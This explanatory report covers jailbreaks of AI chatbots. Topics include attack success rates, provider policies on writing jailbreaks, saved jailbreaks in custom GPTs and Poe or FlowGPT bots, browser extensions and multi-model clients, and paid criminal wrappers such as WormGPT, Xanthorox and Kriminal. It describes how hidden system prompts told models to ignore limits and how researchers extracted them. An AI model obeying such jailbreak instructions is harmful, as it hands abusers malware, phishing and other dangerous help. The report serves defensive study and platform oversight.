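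Adaptive attacks that worked usually did so in the first or second round of refinement, which gives an operator little time to react. The persuasive rewrites needed no refinement. If an account sent ten different requests from the list as persuasive rewrites, Fable 5.1's rate of 7.63% would imply about a 55% chance of at least one harmful answer, so closing the account after ten flags would often be too late.

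These rates are for the models without the safeguards of a finished product. Franco expects system prompts, output filters and monitoring to lower the rates. But the rates are also too low in one respect, because the panel saw only answers that the first judge had flagged. The panel's members disagreed a good deal, with the strictest confirming 20% of the answers it reviewed and the most lenient 66.5%. If Franco had required only one or two votes, Opus 4.8 would have done worse than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 did best under every voting rule.

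The difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may also come partly from a better attacker, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model. Franco replies that a better attacker should have raised the success rates fairly evenly. Instead, the rate for persuasive rewrites rose about eighteenfold, while adaptive search became less successful on child-safety requests. This argument is only partly convincing, because persuasive rewrites get no feedback and depend entirely on how well the attacker model writes, so they might benefit most from a better writer. Franco considers the direction of the change more certain than its size, and says that rerunning the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle the matter.

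### Should a model write jailbreaks on request?

People who test AI systems have good reasons to ask a model for jailbreaks. A red-teamer checking a company's chatbot may need hundreds of test cases, which take a long time to write by hand. Defenders also need attacks to train models on. Anthropic has described a cycle in which one model generates attacks and the company then fine-tunes a model on them to resist similar attacks. The company can repeat this as new kinds of attack appear.

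A good test case is also a working jailbreak, and a user can paste it straight into a chat window, whereas many other kinds of dangerous text require more work before they hurt anyone. An abuser can also easily claim to be a tester. If a popular chatbot wrote jailbreaks for anyone, they would be very easy to obtain, which would raise their rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

How much it helps for a leading commercial model to refuse depends on how much better it would be as an attacker than the models people can already run themselves. Franco's lab ran uncensored models on its own hardware, so a refusal by Claude or ChatGPT wouldn't have stopped the study, or an abuser with the same equipment. Refusing mostly inconveniences honest testers if the commercial model would be only slightly better, but it keeps a real advantage from abusers if the model would be much better. Franco's study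 can't show which is true, because it didn't use a leading commercial model as the attacker.

Purpose also matters. Test cases for a system the user controls have clear defensive value because the user can fix any weaknesses found. The case for helping is much weaker when someone asks for an attack refined against another company's live product, since only that company can fix the weakness. A model can't verify which situation it is in, so a rule based on purpose needs some check on the user outside the conversation.

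### What the providers' policies allow

The main providers all restrict jailbreaking of their own products, but they differ on jailbreaks written for use elsewhere. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking or otherwise bypassing its products' guardrails without prior authorization, and separately forbids using Claude to circumvent other platforms' guardrails. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) comes closest to naming the writing of jailbreaks. It prohibits generating or distributing content that helps people circumvent safety filters, in a section that covers both Google's services and those of others.

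OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The second ban covers only OpenAI's own safeguards, so a jailbreak aimed at another company's model would have to fall under a more general rule, such as the ban on compromising someone else's system. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which applies to Grok, lists jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting" among the banned ways of harming its own service.

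None of the four companies clearly says whether customers may use its model to write jailbreaks for testing their own chatbots. Anthropic's policy allows security testing of systems the user owns, but only within its rules on breaking into computers and networks. Google's wording seems to prohibit such requests, although the company may make exceptions for scientific or educational work. OpenAI can grant exceptions to partners case by case, and SpaceXSI exempts official red teams and people with its written consent, but a small business with no such agreement has to guess whether its testing is allowed. These rules also bind users rather than the model, which may refuse a permitted request or fulfil a prohibited one.

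An outsider who wants to report a jailbreak faces a similar uncertainty. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of models, yet invites people to email the company about jailbreaks. Anthropic welcomes the report, but that policy does not authorise the testing behind it, which leaves the researcher's legal protection unclear.

Testing through an aggregator can require permission too. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* calls such testing valuable but bans it without prior approval, because most providers' terms don't support it. Applicants must describe their research, the models they want to test, the general types of technique and the timetable, and approval generally takes five business days. Customers who test without asking risk being banned by the provider or from the whole platform. Since November, OpenAI has also required services to get its approval before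 giving third parties direct access to its models.

### How a defensive testing tool differs

A defensive tool can contain the same loop as an abusive generator. In *Jailbreaker*, Gupta (2026) describes such a tool from the security company SpecterOps, with separate settings for the target, the attacker and the judge. Anyone can download the code, and Gupta describes no check on whether the user has permission to test the chosen target, so the software alone doesn't stop abusers from using it.

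Jailbreaker's records distinguish it more clearly from a tool built for abuse, since only a tester needs the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. It keeps the original request, final prompt, model configuration, answer and score together, so a tester can repeat the same set after changing a safeguard and compare the results. It also lets the tester run a baseline, in which the target receives the request without a jailbreak. Without it, a tester might credit the jailbreak with answers the model would have given anyway. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 often answered such requests without a jailbreak. The records need protection, however, because they amount to a collection of jailbreaks sorted by how well they work.

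The owner of the target has to give authorisation. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, approved applicants get free access to a special version of the company's latest model and classifiers, but only for authorised red-teaming. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed answers to its test questions about biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This secrecy keeps abusers from getting working attacks, but also stops participants from sharing them with other companies whose models may have the same weakness.

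Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies stricter checks to people who test computer systems rather than AI safeguards. Its Red Team tier is open only to organisations, which must verify their identity and show evidence of their testing work. Each can approve up to 75 users, and Anthropic generally retains their data to watch for misuse. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, and serving customers requires a separate application. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, so an approved tester can't resell access as a wrapper.

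## How do custom chatbot platforms and browser tools distribute jailbreaks?

The creator of a custom chatbot can store a jailbreak on the host platform, which adds it to every conversation, so users need only a link. A browser tool adds the jailbreak from the user's own computer. Operators have more control over custom chatbots because they can remove one for everyone at once, whereas software that people have already installed is harder to withdraw.

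### How a saved jailbreak reaches people who never see it

Making a custom chatbot requires no programming. On OpenAI's platform, where these chatbots are called GPTs, the builder writes instructions in ordinary language. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, the builder can keep a GPT private, share it with anyone who has the link, or list it in the public GPT Store. People who open a public GPT can chat with it but can't see its settings.

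A saved jailbreak works because the model starts afresh with each request. Whenever a user sends a message, the platform sends the model the builder's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. If the instructions contain a jailbreak, the model receives it every time, much as if the user had pasted it in. Placing the jailbreak in the instructions may also make it more effective, because providers commonly train models to give a builder's instructions more weight than a user's messages, for example to keep a travel assistant on the subject of travel.

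Storing the jailbreak in one place also makes it easier to repair. When a model update stops it from working, the builder can replace the text once, and everyone who uses the same link gets the new version.

Hiding a chatbot's prompt doesn't keep it secret for long. Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT in 2023. Of these, 143 displayed their prompts openly, so anyone could copy and republish them. The other 55 hid theirs, but the researchers got 54 of those chatbots to reveal them.

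### Malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT in 2023

To find these chatbots, Lin and colleagues began with advertisements for criminal AI services. They used GPT-4 to identify the main topics, which gave them 73 search terms for the two platforms. They then ran a classifier for "not safe for work" content on each chatbot's title, description, welcome message and visible prompt.

The researchers then asked the flagged chatbots for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing web pages, sending each request three times. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one answer was usable, meaning that the code compiled, most people could read the email, or a browser could display the page.

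| | Poe | FlowGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots found by search | 575 | 174 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 417 | 154 |
| Confirmed by testing | 125 | 73 |
| Accounts that owned the confirmed chatbots | 109 | 54 |
| Confirmed chatbots still available in March 2024 | 87 | 63 |

Of the 198 confirmed chatbots, 184 produced malicious code, 80 produced phishing emails and 31 produced phishing pages. All but two of the chatbots ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and 174 used GPT-3.5. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had a chance to block the requests, even though the chatbots were on other companies' sites.

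The test alone can't show that the saved jailbreaks caused the harmful answers, because GPT-3.5 might have given some of those answers without a jailbreak. The prompts are better evidence of the builders' intent. Lin and colleagues obtained them for 197 of the 198 chatbots and classed them as jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks were also unreliable. On average, only 26% of answers to malicious code requests on Poe and 30% on FlowGPT contained code that compiled. Around half of the requests for phishing pages were refused on ethical grounds.

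The chatbots were nevertheless popular. On FlowGPT, the malicious ones averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 ordinary chatbots, even though the ordinary ones came from FlowGPT's main page and were popular themselves. But a few heavily used chatbots can greatly raise an average, and the figures count every use, regardless of purpose. Screening for "not safe for work" text would also have favoured chatbots used for sexual conversation. The figures are therefore good evidence of demand for chatbots with fewer restrictions, but weak evidence of demand for malware.

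Lin and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for the names of the chatbots, while FlowGPT didn't reply. By March 2024, 150 of the 198 chatbots were still available, and the researchers found no clear evidence that their reports had caused the other 48 to disappear.

XXXGPT, which cost $90 a month, was the criminal service whose free sample stayed on Poe throughout the study. Removing the sample would have taken away a convenient way for buyers to try the product before paying, though it wouldn't have closed the paid service.

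### The Godmode GPT

OpenAI acted much faster in May 2024, when the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, then posting as Pliny the Prompter, released a custom GPT called Godmode. Pliny made it with OpenAI's GPT editor, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*, and it ran on GPT-4o, then the company's newest model. Pliny announced it on X with sample answers about making drugs and incendiary weapons. Journalists at the news site Futurism also got it to answer questions that ChatGPT would normally refuse.

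Godmode lasted only a few hours. BGR reported that OpenAI told Futurism it had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". The XXXGPT sample, by contrast, had stayed on Poe for at least eight months. Differences in the two companies' policies or staffing may explain part of the gap, but publicity probably explains much of it, because Godmode's maker had advertised it publicly and a reporter had asked OpenAI about it. The case shows that a platform can remove a jailbreak chatbot quickly once it knows about it, but not how quickly OpenAI would have found one that nobody announced.

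Removing Godmode also may not have fixed the weakness in GPT-4o. BGR's reporter was sure that OpenAI had taken steps against similar instructions, but this was an assumption. Without such steps, another builder could have put the same text into a new GPT.

### An audit of 782 custom GPTs

Systematic testing can find chatbots that news reports miss. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searched the GPT Store and checked whether the GPTs it found followed OpenAI's rules. The search used keywords related to romance (such as "girlfriend"), cybersecurity (such as "hacking") and academic work (such as "homework"). It took less than 25 minutes and returned 821 GPTs, of which 782 completed the test.

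GPT-4o read each GPT's title and description and wrote five requests to match. A cybersecurity GPT, for example, might receive a request for help secretly monitoring someone's online activity. The requests used no role-play or other disguise, so the audit tested how the GPTs responded to direct requests. GPT-4o then judged the answers against the researchers' detailed version of OpenAI's policy. A GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the rules.

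By this standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romance, about two thirds for academic work and 7.4% for cybersecurity. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many GPTs of each kind the search found, and isn't an estimate for the whole store. Most of the failures concerned romantic companionship or cheating on coursework, which OpenAI prohibited on its platform but are far less dangerous than malware.

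The cybersecurity figure is more relevant to jailbreak tools, but many of those failures were borderline. They often happened when a request didn't mention consent or legality and the GPT treated the purpose as legitimate. One GPT gave guidance on monitoring software, refused when the request stated that the user had not consented, and helped again when the request omitted this.

In a small test, the judge agreed with a human on about 39 of 40 pairs of requests and answers. But small errors add up because one bad answer is enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, a GPT that gave five acceptable answers would have a 12% chance of failing (1 − 0.975⁵). The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share in cybersecurity, since only 7.4% of those GPTs failed.

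Rodriguez and colleagues left out disguised requests because people couldn't agree on how to judge the answers. Three researchers agreed closely on direct requests (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.826, where 1 is complete agreement), but hardly better than chance on requests framed as fiction or role-play (0.126). Real users disguise requests this way and hold longer conversations, so the researchers describe their failure rate as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the GPTs' behaviour if the judge raised few false alarms.

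Popularity was a poor predictor of compliance. Compliant and non-compliant GPTs differed in their number of chats, but too little to matter in practice. One of the most widely used academic GPTs wrote a complete university essay, although it was described only as a tool for searching and summarising documents.

### Deliberate jailbreaks and inherited weaknesses

A custom GPT can break a rule because its builder wanted it to or because the underlying model would have done so anyway. To separate the two causes, Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the tests for 688 of the GPTs on ChatGPT with no custom instructions. GPT-4 got the same pass or fail result as the custom GPT 93.0% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 92.7% of the time.

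Of the 382 custom GPTs in this group that failed, 348 failed on requests that plain GPT-4 also failed. In the other 34 cases only the custom GPT failed, and in another 14 cases only plain GPT-4 did. Random variation in the answers alone should make the last two numbers about equal, so custom instructions seem to have made compliance slightly worse. Most of the failures would probably have happened without them.

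The comparison is less convincing for romance. OpenAI's rule prohibited GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", so it depended on the builder's purpose. Plain ChatGPT may play along with an affectionate message without being a dedicated companion. A GPT whose name and description presented it as a girlfriend broke the rule even if the plain model would give similar answers. Some romantic GPTs also adopted a fixed romantic character or linked to outside services with similar chatbots, which the plain models did not do.

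The remedy depends on the cause. If a homework GPT writes an essay that ChatGPT would write for anyone, removing the GPT achieves almost nothing, and OpenAI has to change either the model or the rule. If a chatbot's instructions tell the model to ignore its safeguards, as Godmode's did, removing the chatbot takes away something users couldn't get just by asking.

Outside auditors have to infer from a custom chatbot's answers whether its instructions or the underlying model caused a failure. A host platform can usually read the instructions too, and can run the same requests with and without them. It could then remove the chatbots whose instructions make the model less safe and report the other failures to the model provider.

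### What the host platform can do

Reviewing chatbots before listing them lets a platform block one before the public can use it. When the GPT Store opened in January 2024, OpenAI used automated and human review and let users report GPTs, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools*. A survey by the news site TechCrunch still found numerous GPTs that seemed to break the store's rules, according to *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*.

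A builder can edit a GPT after publishing it and update the live version, so a check at the first listing is of limited use unless the platform repeats it for each update. Review is weaker still for Poe chatbots that run on a builder's own server, because Poe may only be able to test how they answer.

Builder verification makes it harder for someone to return after a ban. To list a GPT publicly, a builder may have to confirm a name through billing details or prove ownership of a web domain. This could matter a good deal because the 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT belonged to 163 accounts, so most accounts had only one. A ban would have done little to deter their owners if they could open a new account in minutes. But verification doesn't reveal what a builder intends, and it takes anonymity away from honest builders.

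A platform can also limit search by hiding certain chatbots or returning nothing for certain words. Rodriguez and colleagues could still find romantic companions, which OpenAI prohibited, by searching for "girlfriend". Blocking that word would have hidden few GPTs that followed the rules. Blocking cybersecurity terms would have been a mistake, because more than 12 cybersecurity GPTs passed the audit for every one that failed. Search limits are most useful against casual browsing, because they don't block direct links, and Godmode spread through a post on X.

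Repeated testing is cheap. The audit cost $10.06 in model fees, or about 1.3 cents per GPT, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of a human reviewer's time costs about $1.25. At the same rate, a platform could test 100,000 chatbots for about $1,300. It would need to repeat the tests regularly, because builders edit their instructions and providers change the underlying models.

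Each test also needs several attempts. If a saved jailbreak works 30% of the time, three attempts have a 66% chance of exposing it and ten have a 97% chance.

The bigger problem with testing is false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a platform's 10,000 chatbots contain a jailbreak, and that the test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 90 chatbots that contain a jailbreak and 198 that don't, so more than two thirds of automatic removals would be mistakes. The platform would do better to have a person review the flagged chatbots, which means checking 288 rather than all 10,000.

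Removal is the strongest of these controls, but it depends on reports reaching someone who can act on them. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI their evidence. Five days later, the company thanked the researchers and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unfeasible for so many. Two weeks after that, OpenAI had removed seven. These included GPTs for black-hat hacking and cheating on coursework, and one that gave sexual guidance to teenagers. A way to submit reports in bulk would have taken OpenAI little effort to provide and might have led to many more removals.

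Organisations can also protect their own staff by limiting which outside GPTs they can use. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that a workspace can allow all outside GPTs, only those its owner has approved, or none. Such limits work even when the public store misses a jailbreak, but they don't help anyone outside the organisation.

### Complaints of wrongful removal

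Stricter removal also hurts honest builders, and some have complained on OpenAI's developer forum. In *My GPT*, a builder complained that OpenAI had removed a GPT that dozens of people had called helpful. According to the notice, the fix would be quick, but the builder still couldn't list the GPT again and had found no direct way to appeal. In *My GPT "Sprite Me Baby" was taken down*, the builder of a GPT described as a simple art tool had tried Discord, email, the forum and the help chat without success. Someone in the thread was eventually able to appeal.

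Later complaints concern the appeal system itself. In *Appeal button in Custom GPTs is not displayed*, a builder had lost the listing for a legal information assistant after several months and couldn't find the appeal button mentioned in OpenAI's instructions.

Blumenthal, who built a GPT that answered questions about newly unsealed court documents on Jeffrey Epstein, told the Daily Dot that it had shut down before he could add most of the documents. OpenAI had warned him that some requests linked to his account violated its policies and that he could lose access. He said there was no way to appeal.

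These accounts can't show how often OpenAI makes mistakes, because they give only the builders' side and people whose GPTs stayed up had no reason to post. Some of the removals may have been correct. Even so, the complaints consistently describe builders losing their audience without learning what they had done wrong. Honest builders then can't correct the problem, and the removal may not stop dishonest ones from starting again.

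Builders can now appeal through a link in the removal email or an online form, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. During the review, they can usually keep using the GPT privately but can't edit or share it. Instead of appealing, they can change the GPT and try to share it again. Freezing the GPT during an appeal prevents builders from altering the evidence, but it also means a slow decision does more harm to those who did nothing wrong.

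### The stores in late 2026

OpenAI is closing the GPT Store as it retires custom GPTs. People with personal accounts could still edit their existing GPTs in August, according to an OpenAI help article quoted in a forum post, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create GPTs on October 26. Those with an approved delay can keep using their existing GPTs past December 11 and into February 2027, though OpenAI's help pages give conflicting final dates of February 11 and February 28.

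The Enterprise deadline also affects people outside those workspaces. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT retires on the deadline for the workspace that created it, whatever kind of account its users have. The retirement covers every ChatGPT plan, but the detailed dates apply to Enterprise. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills* reports that Google will also retire Gems, the custom versions of its Gemini chatbot, from March 2027.

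OpenAI presents the change as a product improvement and doesn't attribute it to abuse. Plugins, which replace GPTs, can combine reusable instructions, reference files and connections to other software. They could also carry a jailbreak, since a "skill" in a plugin is largely a set of saved instructions. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit the descriptions that a model reads from overriding the platform's safeguards, even through encoded or obscured instructions. OpenAI can remove an approved plugin if it later finds a violation.

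Builders also face stricter checks than they did in the early GPT Store. Every publisher must verify an identity as an individual or a business, and OpenAI's *Submit plugins* warns that reviewers may reject a submission if the identity doesn't match. Every skill must also pass automated safety and security scans, which can take up to two hours.

Some plugins also connect to a server that the developer runs. These plugins are harder to review because the developer can change what the server does without changing the plugin's listing. OpenAI requires the developer to list each operation the model can call, and bans general-purpose commands that could perform other operations after approval. It also rejects plugins that mainly relay requests to another company's service without permission, which should keep most wrappers out of the directory.

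These rules look well suited to the problems that the audits found, but the directory is too new for a fair comparison. An automated scan can make the same kinds of mistake as Rodriguez and colleagues' judge. The rules apply only to OpenAI's directory. The detailed evidence on Poe and FlowGPT ends in the first half of 2024, so it can't show whether those platforms have improved since then.

### Tools that run in the browser

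A browser extension is a small program that adds features to a web browser. With the user's permission, it can read and change the pages of a particular site. A jailbreak extension can use this ability to add a saved prompt to whatever the user types into a chatbot's normal page. The extension's maker, like the builder of a custom chatbot, can send all users an improved version through an update.

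A user script does the same kind of work but is usually a short text file. The user installs a general-purpose extension called a user-script manager, which runs scripts from many authors. Most scripts are unrelated to jailbreaking and do things like change a site's layout.

Both kinds of tool run on the user's machine, but the chatbot's model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider receives the jailbreak along with the request and can apply its classifiers to the whole text. It also knows which account sent the message. It may not know that an extension wrote part of the message, because the result can look the same as text the user pasted in. Closing the account stops one user, but the extension's maker may never have sent the provider a request.

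These tools also put their users at risk. A browser extension that can change a chatbot's page can usually read it too, so someone who installs a jailbreak extension from an anonymous maker may be giving that person access to everything they discuss with the chatbot.

A browser client replaces the chatbot's page with its own chat window and sends requests to models through an API. Some clients use an aggregator to send one prompt to many models at once, then show all the answers or select one. People also use these clients for ordinary comparisons, such as seeing which model translates a letter best.

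A jailbreaker who sends a forbidden request to several models needs only one of them to answer. Suppose a client sends the request to ten models. Nine answer such requests 1% of the time, and the tenth answers them half the time. If their responses are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is about 54%. If the nine stronger models never answered, the chance would still be 50%. It depends almost entirely on the model with the weakest safeguards, so providers with good safeguards can do little to reduce it by improving them further. But the model with the weakest safeguards may also be less capable, in which case the user gets a less useful answer.

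When an aggregator relays a user's request to ten models, each provider receives one copy, while the aggregator receives all ten from the same account. Sending a prompt to many models isn't suspicious in itself, but an account that repeatedly does so with requests that most of the models refuse is a better candidate for review.

| Browser tool | Whose account the request comes from | Who can interrupt it |
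|---|---|---|
| Extension | The user's account with the chatbot | The provider can close the account. The extension store can remove the extension. |
| User script | The user's account with the chatbot | The provider can close the account. The site that hosts the script can remove it. |
| Client with the user's own API key | The user's account with the aggregator | The aggregator can close the account, which stops one user. |
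| Client with the maker's API key | The maker's account with the aggregator | The aggregator can close the account, which stops every user who depends on it. |

An API key is a secret code that identifies the account to charge. A tool maker who pays for all users' requests normally sends them through a server that holds the key, because users could otherwise copy it. Operators then have one account to close. When users supply their own keys, operators have no single account to close, and the tool may need no server except the one that delivers its web page.

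### What extension stores, code hosts and aggregators can withdraw

An extension store can refuse a new extension, reject an update or remove the listing. Google can also disable extensions that people have already installed, as it does with malware. Disabling a tool that only adds text to a chat box would be a more drastic step, because the user chose to install it and it may not harm the computer.

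The Chrome Web Store's new ban on extensions designed to get around AI safeguards gives Google a clear reason to remove the obvious cases. Extensions with mixed uses are harder to judge. Many people save ordinary prompts in an extension so that they don't have to retype them, and one of those prompts could be a jailbreak. The ban probably doesn't apply then, because the extension wasn't designed for jailbreaking. The ban does seem to apply if the extension's maker supplies the jailbreaks, so a reviewer has to examine the saved text as well as the code.

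A browser extension store has little control over user scripts because it reviews the script manager but usually not each script that people run with it. Removing the manager would stop the jailbreak scripts, but also far more harmless ones. The site that hosts a jailbreak script is better placed to act because it can remove that script alone.

Code hosts can remove a client's source code and, if they also serve its web page, take the working client offline. Losing the page can cut off many users, who have only a link and wouldn't know how to run the code themselves.

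Code hosts also have reasons to be cautious. In 2021 GitHub revised its rules to explicitly allow security code with both defensive and harmful uses, while reserving the right to restrict code used in active attacks. A client that sends one prompt to ten models could belong to a red-teamer, so it is harder to judge than a repository that advertises its jailbreaks for evading safeguards on public services.

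An aggregator can cut off the models a client depends on by cancelling a key, closing the account behind it or no longer offering a particular model to that customer. These measures don't remove the software, but they take effect immediately, even for copies that no store or code host can reach. OpenRouter already prohibits jailbreak testing without prior approval, so it can act without proving that a customer meant to cause harm.

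Aggregators also have a commercial reason to enforce such rules, since they depend on providers for the models they sell. OpenAI now requires services to get its approval before reselling direct access, which strengthens this incentive. A banned user may move to another aggregator or open accounts with several providers directly, but each change takes time and may require new payment details. When a client's users supply their own keys, the aggregator has to enforce its rules against each account separately.

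## What do paid jailbreak services run on?

Paid jailbreak services mostly run on models that their sellers didn't make. The services that researchers have traced were wrappers around a commercial model, open-weight models trained by others, or just jailbreak prompts, although many sellers advertise an independent criminal AI. A few of the newest services remain untraced, so their sellers could be telling the truth, but none has offered proof.

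### The first services, in 2023

Lin and colleagues studied paid services as well as the public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT. They searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 keywords related to language models and collected 13,353 listings, covering November 30, 2022 to October 12, 2023. GPT-4 picked out the likely advertisements and the researchers checked them by hand, which left 25 advertisements for 14 services. The earliest was for CodeGPT, in April 2023, and ten of the services appeared in July and August.

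The researchers bought seven of the services and got free samples of two more. They identified the backend models in several ways. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which showed the OpenAI model each program called. BadGPT ran on a website, so the researchers monitored the traffic between the site and their computer. XXXGPT's sample was on Poe, where the chatbot's page listed the model.

Lin and colleagues found only clues to which models DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT ran on. EscapeGPT's traffic, for instance, contained the name of GPT-3.5 and the label of a jailbreak. To check the clues, they trained a classifier to identify which model had written an answer. They sent 20 malicious requests to each of six candidate models, six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and trained the classifier on the 15,114 answers they received. On answers not used in training, its precision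 and recall were both 0.87, which means that about 87% of its attributions were right and that it recognised about 87% of each model's answers. The classifier would have named one of the six candidates even if a service ran on some other model, so its results are convincing mainly because they matched the clues.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Backend model | Answers to malicious code requests that compiled |
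|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 once | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 57% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 65% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An uncensored version of Llama 2 | 21% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | None; the product was a jailbreak prompt | 29% |
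| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | None; the product was a jailbreak prompt | 11% |

None of the nine services had its own model, and six depended on OpenAI. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT didn't contain a jailbreak, because the older Davinci models refused so little that the sellers could pass requests on unchanged.

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month but seems to have been ordinary GPT-3.5 without a jailbreak, while Evil-GPT did much better for a one-time payment of $10. Scores for the three services running on GPT-3.5 ranged from 5% to 67%, so the seller's additions probably mattered more than the choice of model.

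### What the output was worth

Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for programs to exploit two named flaws in VICIdial, an open-source call-centre system, and tested the programs against a vulnerable copy. Of the 50 programs, 22 compiled, but none worked. Five contained the right general kind of attack. Most of the others just printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it.

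The services did a little better against WebGoat, a training system with deliberate weaknesses. Seven of 39 compilable programs succeeded there, including some the researchers had requested for a third flaw. The services could therefore produce a textbook attack but couldn't adapt it to a real product.

The criminal tools' phishing was also unimpressive. Lin and colleagues showed emails and web pages to 83 people in the United States, who recognised 78% of the tools' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. They recognised 73% of the tools' phishing pages and 58% of the older ones. However, they also mistook nearly four in ten genuine emails for phishing, which suggests they were suspicious in general, and they couldn't see sender addresses or links.

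The researchers' choice of requests may explain part of the difference. They took their requests from the sellers' own demonstrations, and about three quarters of the resulting emails urgently asked for things like account details or a money transfer. Most of the older emails instead invited the recipient to get in touch or open an attachment. The services might have produced subtler emails if asked for them.

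Lin and colleagues also compared the services' output with 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages and found no close match. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a model words its answers differently each time and 71 emails is a small sample.

All these results come from 2023 models, and current models write far better code. A wrapper improves whenever its seller switches to a better backend, so the failed exploits are weak evidence about what a service running on a 2026 model can do.

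### Revenue and fraud

Some buyers paid for services they never received. BLACKHATGPT was the most expensive of the 14 services, at $199 a month. According to its website, buyers would receive access by email automatically once their payment cleared. Lin and colleagues paid but never received access, and the same happened with WormGPT and FraudGPT. Forum users also complained that WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD were scams. DarkBERT's seller refused to deal with the researchers after they asked what the product could do.

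This fraud is easy to commit because the seller needs only a name, some screenshots and a cryptocurrency address, and a buyer who wanted malware is unlikely to complain to the police. It also weakens a comparison that Lin and colleagues make between these services and ordinary malware. They note that one computer worm sold for $399, twice the price of BLACKHATGPT, but the lower price doesn't benefit a buyer who never receives the product.

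WormGPT nevertheless took in money. Lin and colleagues found that two cryptocurrency addresses it used received 84 payments between July 20 and September 12, 2023, worth $28,325 in total. They report that the bitcoin payments came to about 0.241 bitcoin, worth $26,783, which implies a price of about $111,000 per bitcoin. But bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 in those weeks, which would make 0.241 bitcoin worth only $6,000 or $7,000. Either the number of coins or the dollar figure is wrong, and the true total may be much lower.

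The payments that Lin and colleagues traced also continued for five weeks after the service had supposedly closed. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) dates the closure to August 8, the day the journalist Brian Krebs named the man he had identified as the service's creator. Some customers apparently paid for a closed service, which would fit the complaints.

### How researchers traced the newer services

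Criminals still struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its main example is Xanthorox, although the seller claimed to use custom-built models on private servers, with no help from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, had already doubted this. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, they describe asking the chatbot for its system prompt and receiving it. Much of the prompt consisted of instructions to disregard the model's guidelines, which would be unnecessary if the seller had trained an uncensored model. When they asked what the model was, the chatbot's answer was Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's infrastructure.

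A chatbot's answer about itself is weak evidence because the seller can dictate it and models often misidentify themselves. Xanthorox is the best-supported of the recent cases because Google could check its own records, and it confirmed to Trend Micro that the service had been using Google's models in violation of its policy. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, connected by free open-source software. Google then disabled all the accounts it had identified and the associated projects in AI Studio, its service for developers.

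The main evidence for what Kriminal runs on is the code that its seller's website sends to visitors' browsers. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, this code lists Kriminal's suppliers, with links to the pages where its operators top up their credit. It lists xAI, the developer of Grok, as the main engine for all chats, and the aggregator OpenRouter as the route to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. It also lists Anthropic's Claude as an option for long documents, but doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to it.

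Kriminal appears to run on Grok, although its advertisement denied that the service was a jailbreak around another company's API. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot to name its model, it answered Grok 4. It also revealed a system prompt that told the model to ignore any limits. The website's code lists versions of Grok 3, not Grok 4, so the version is less certain than the provider.

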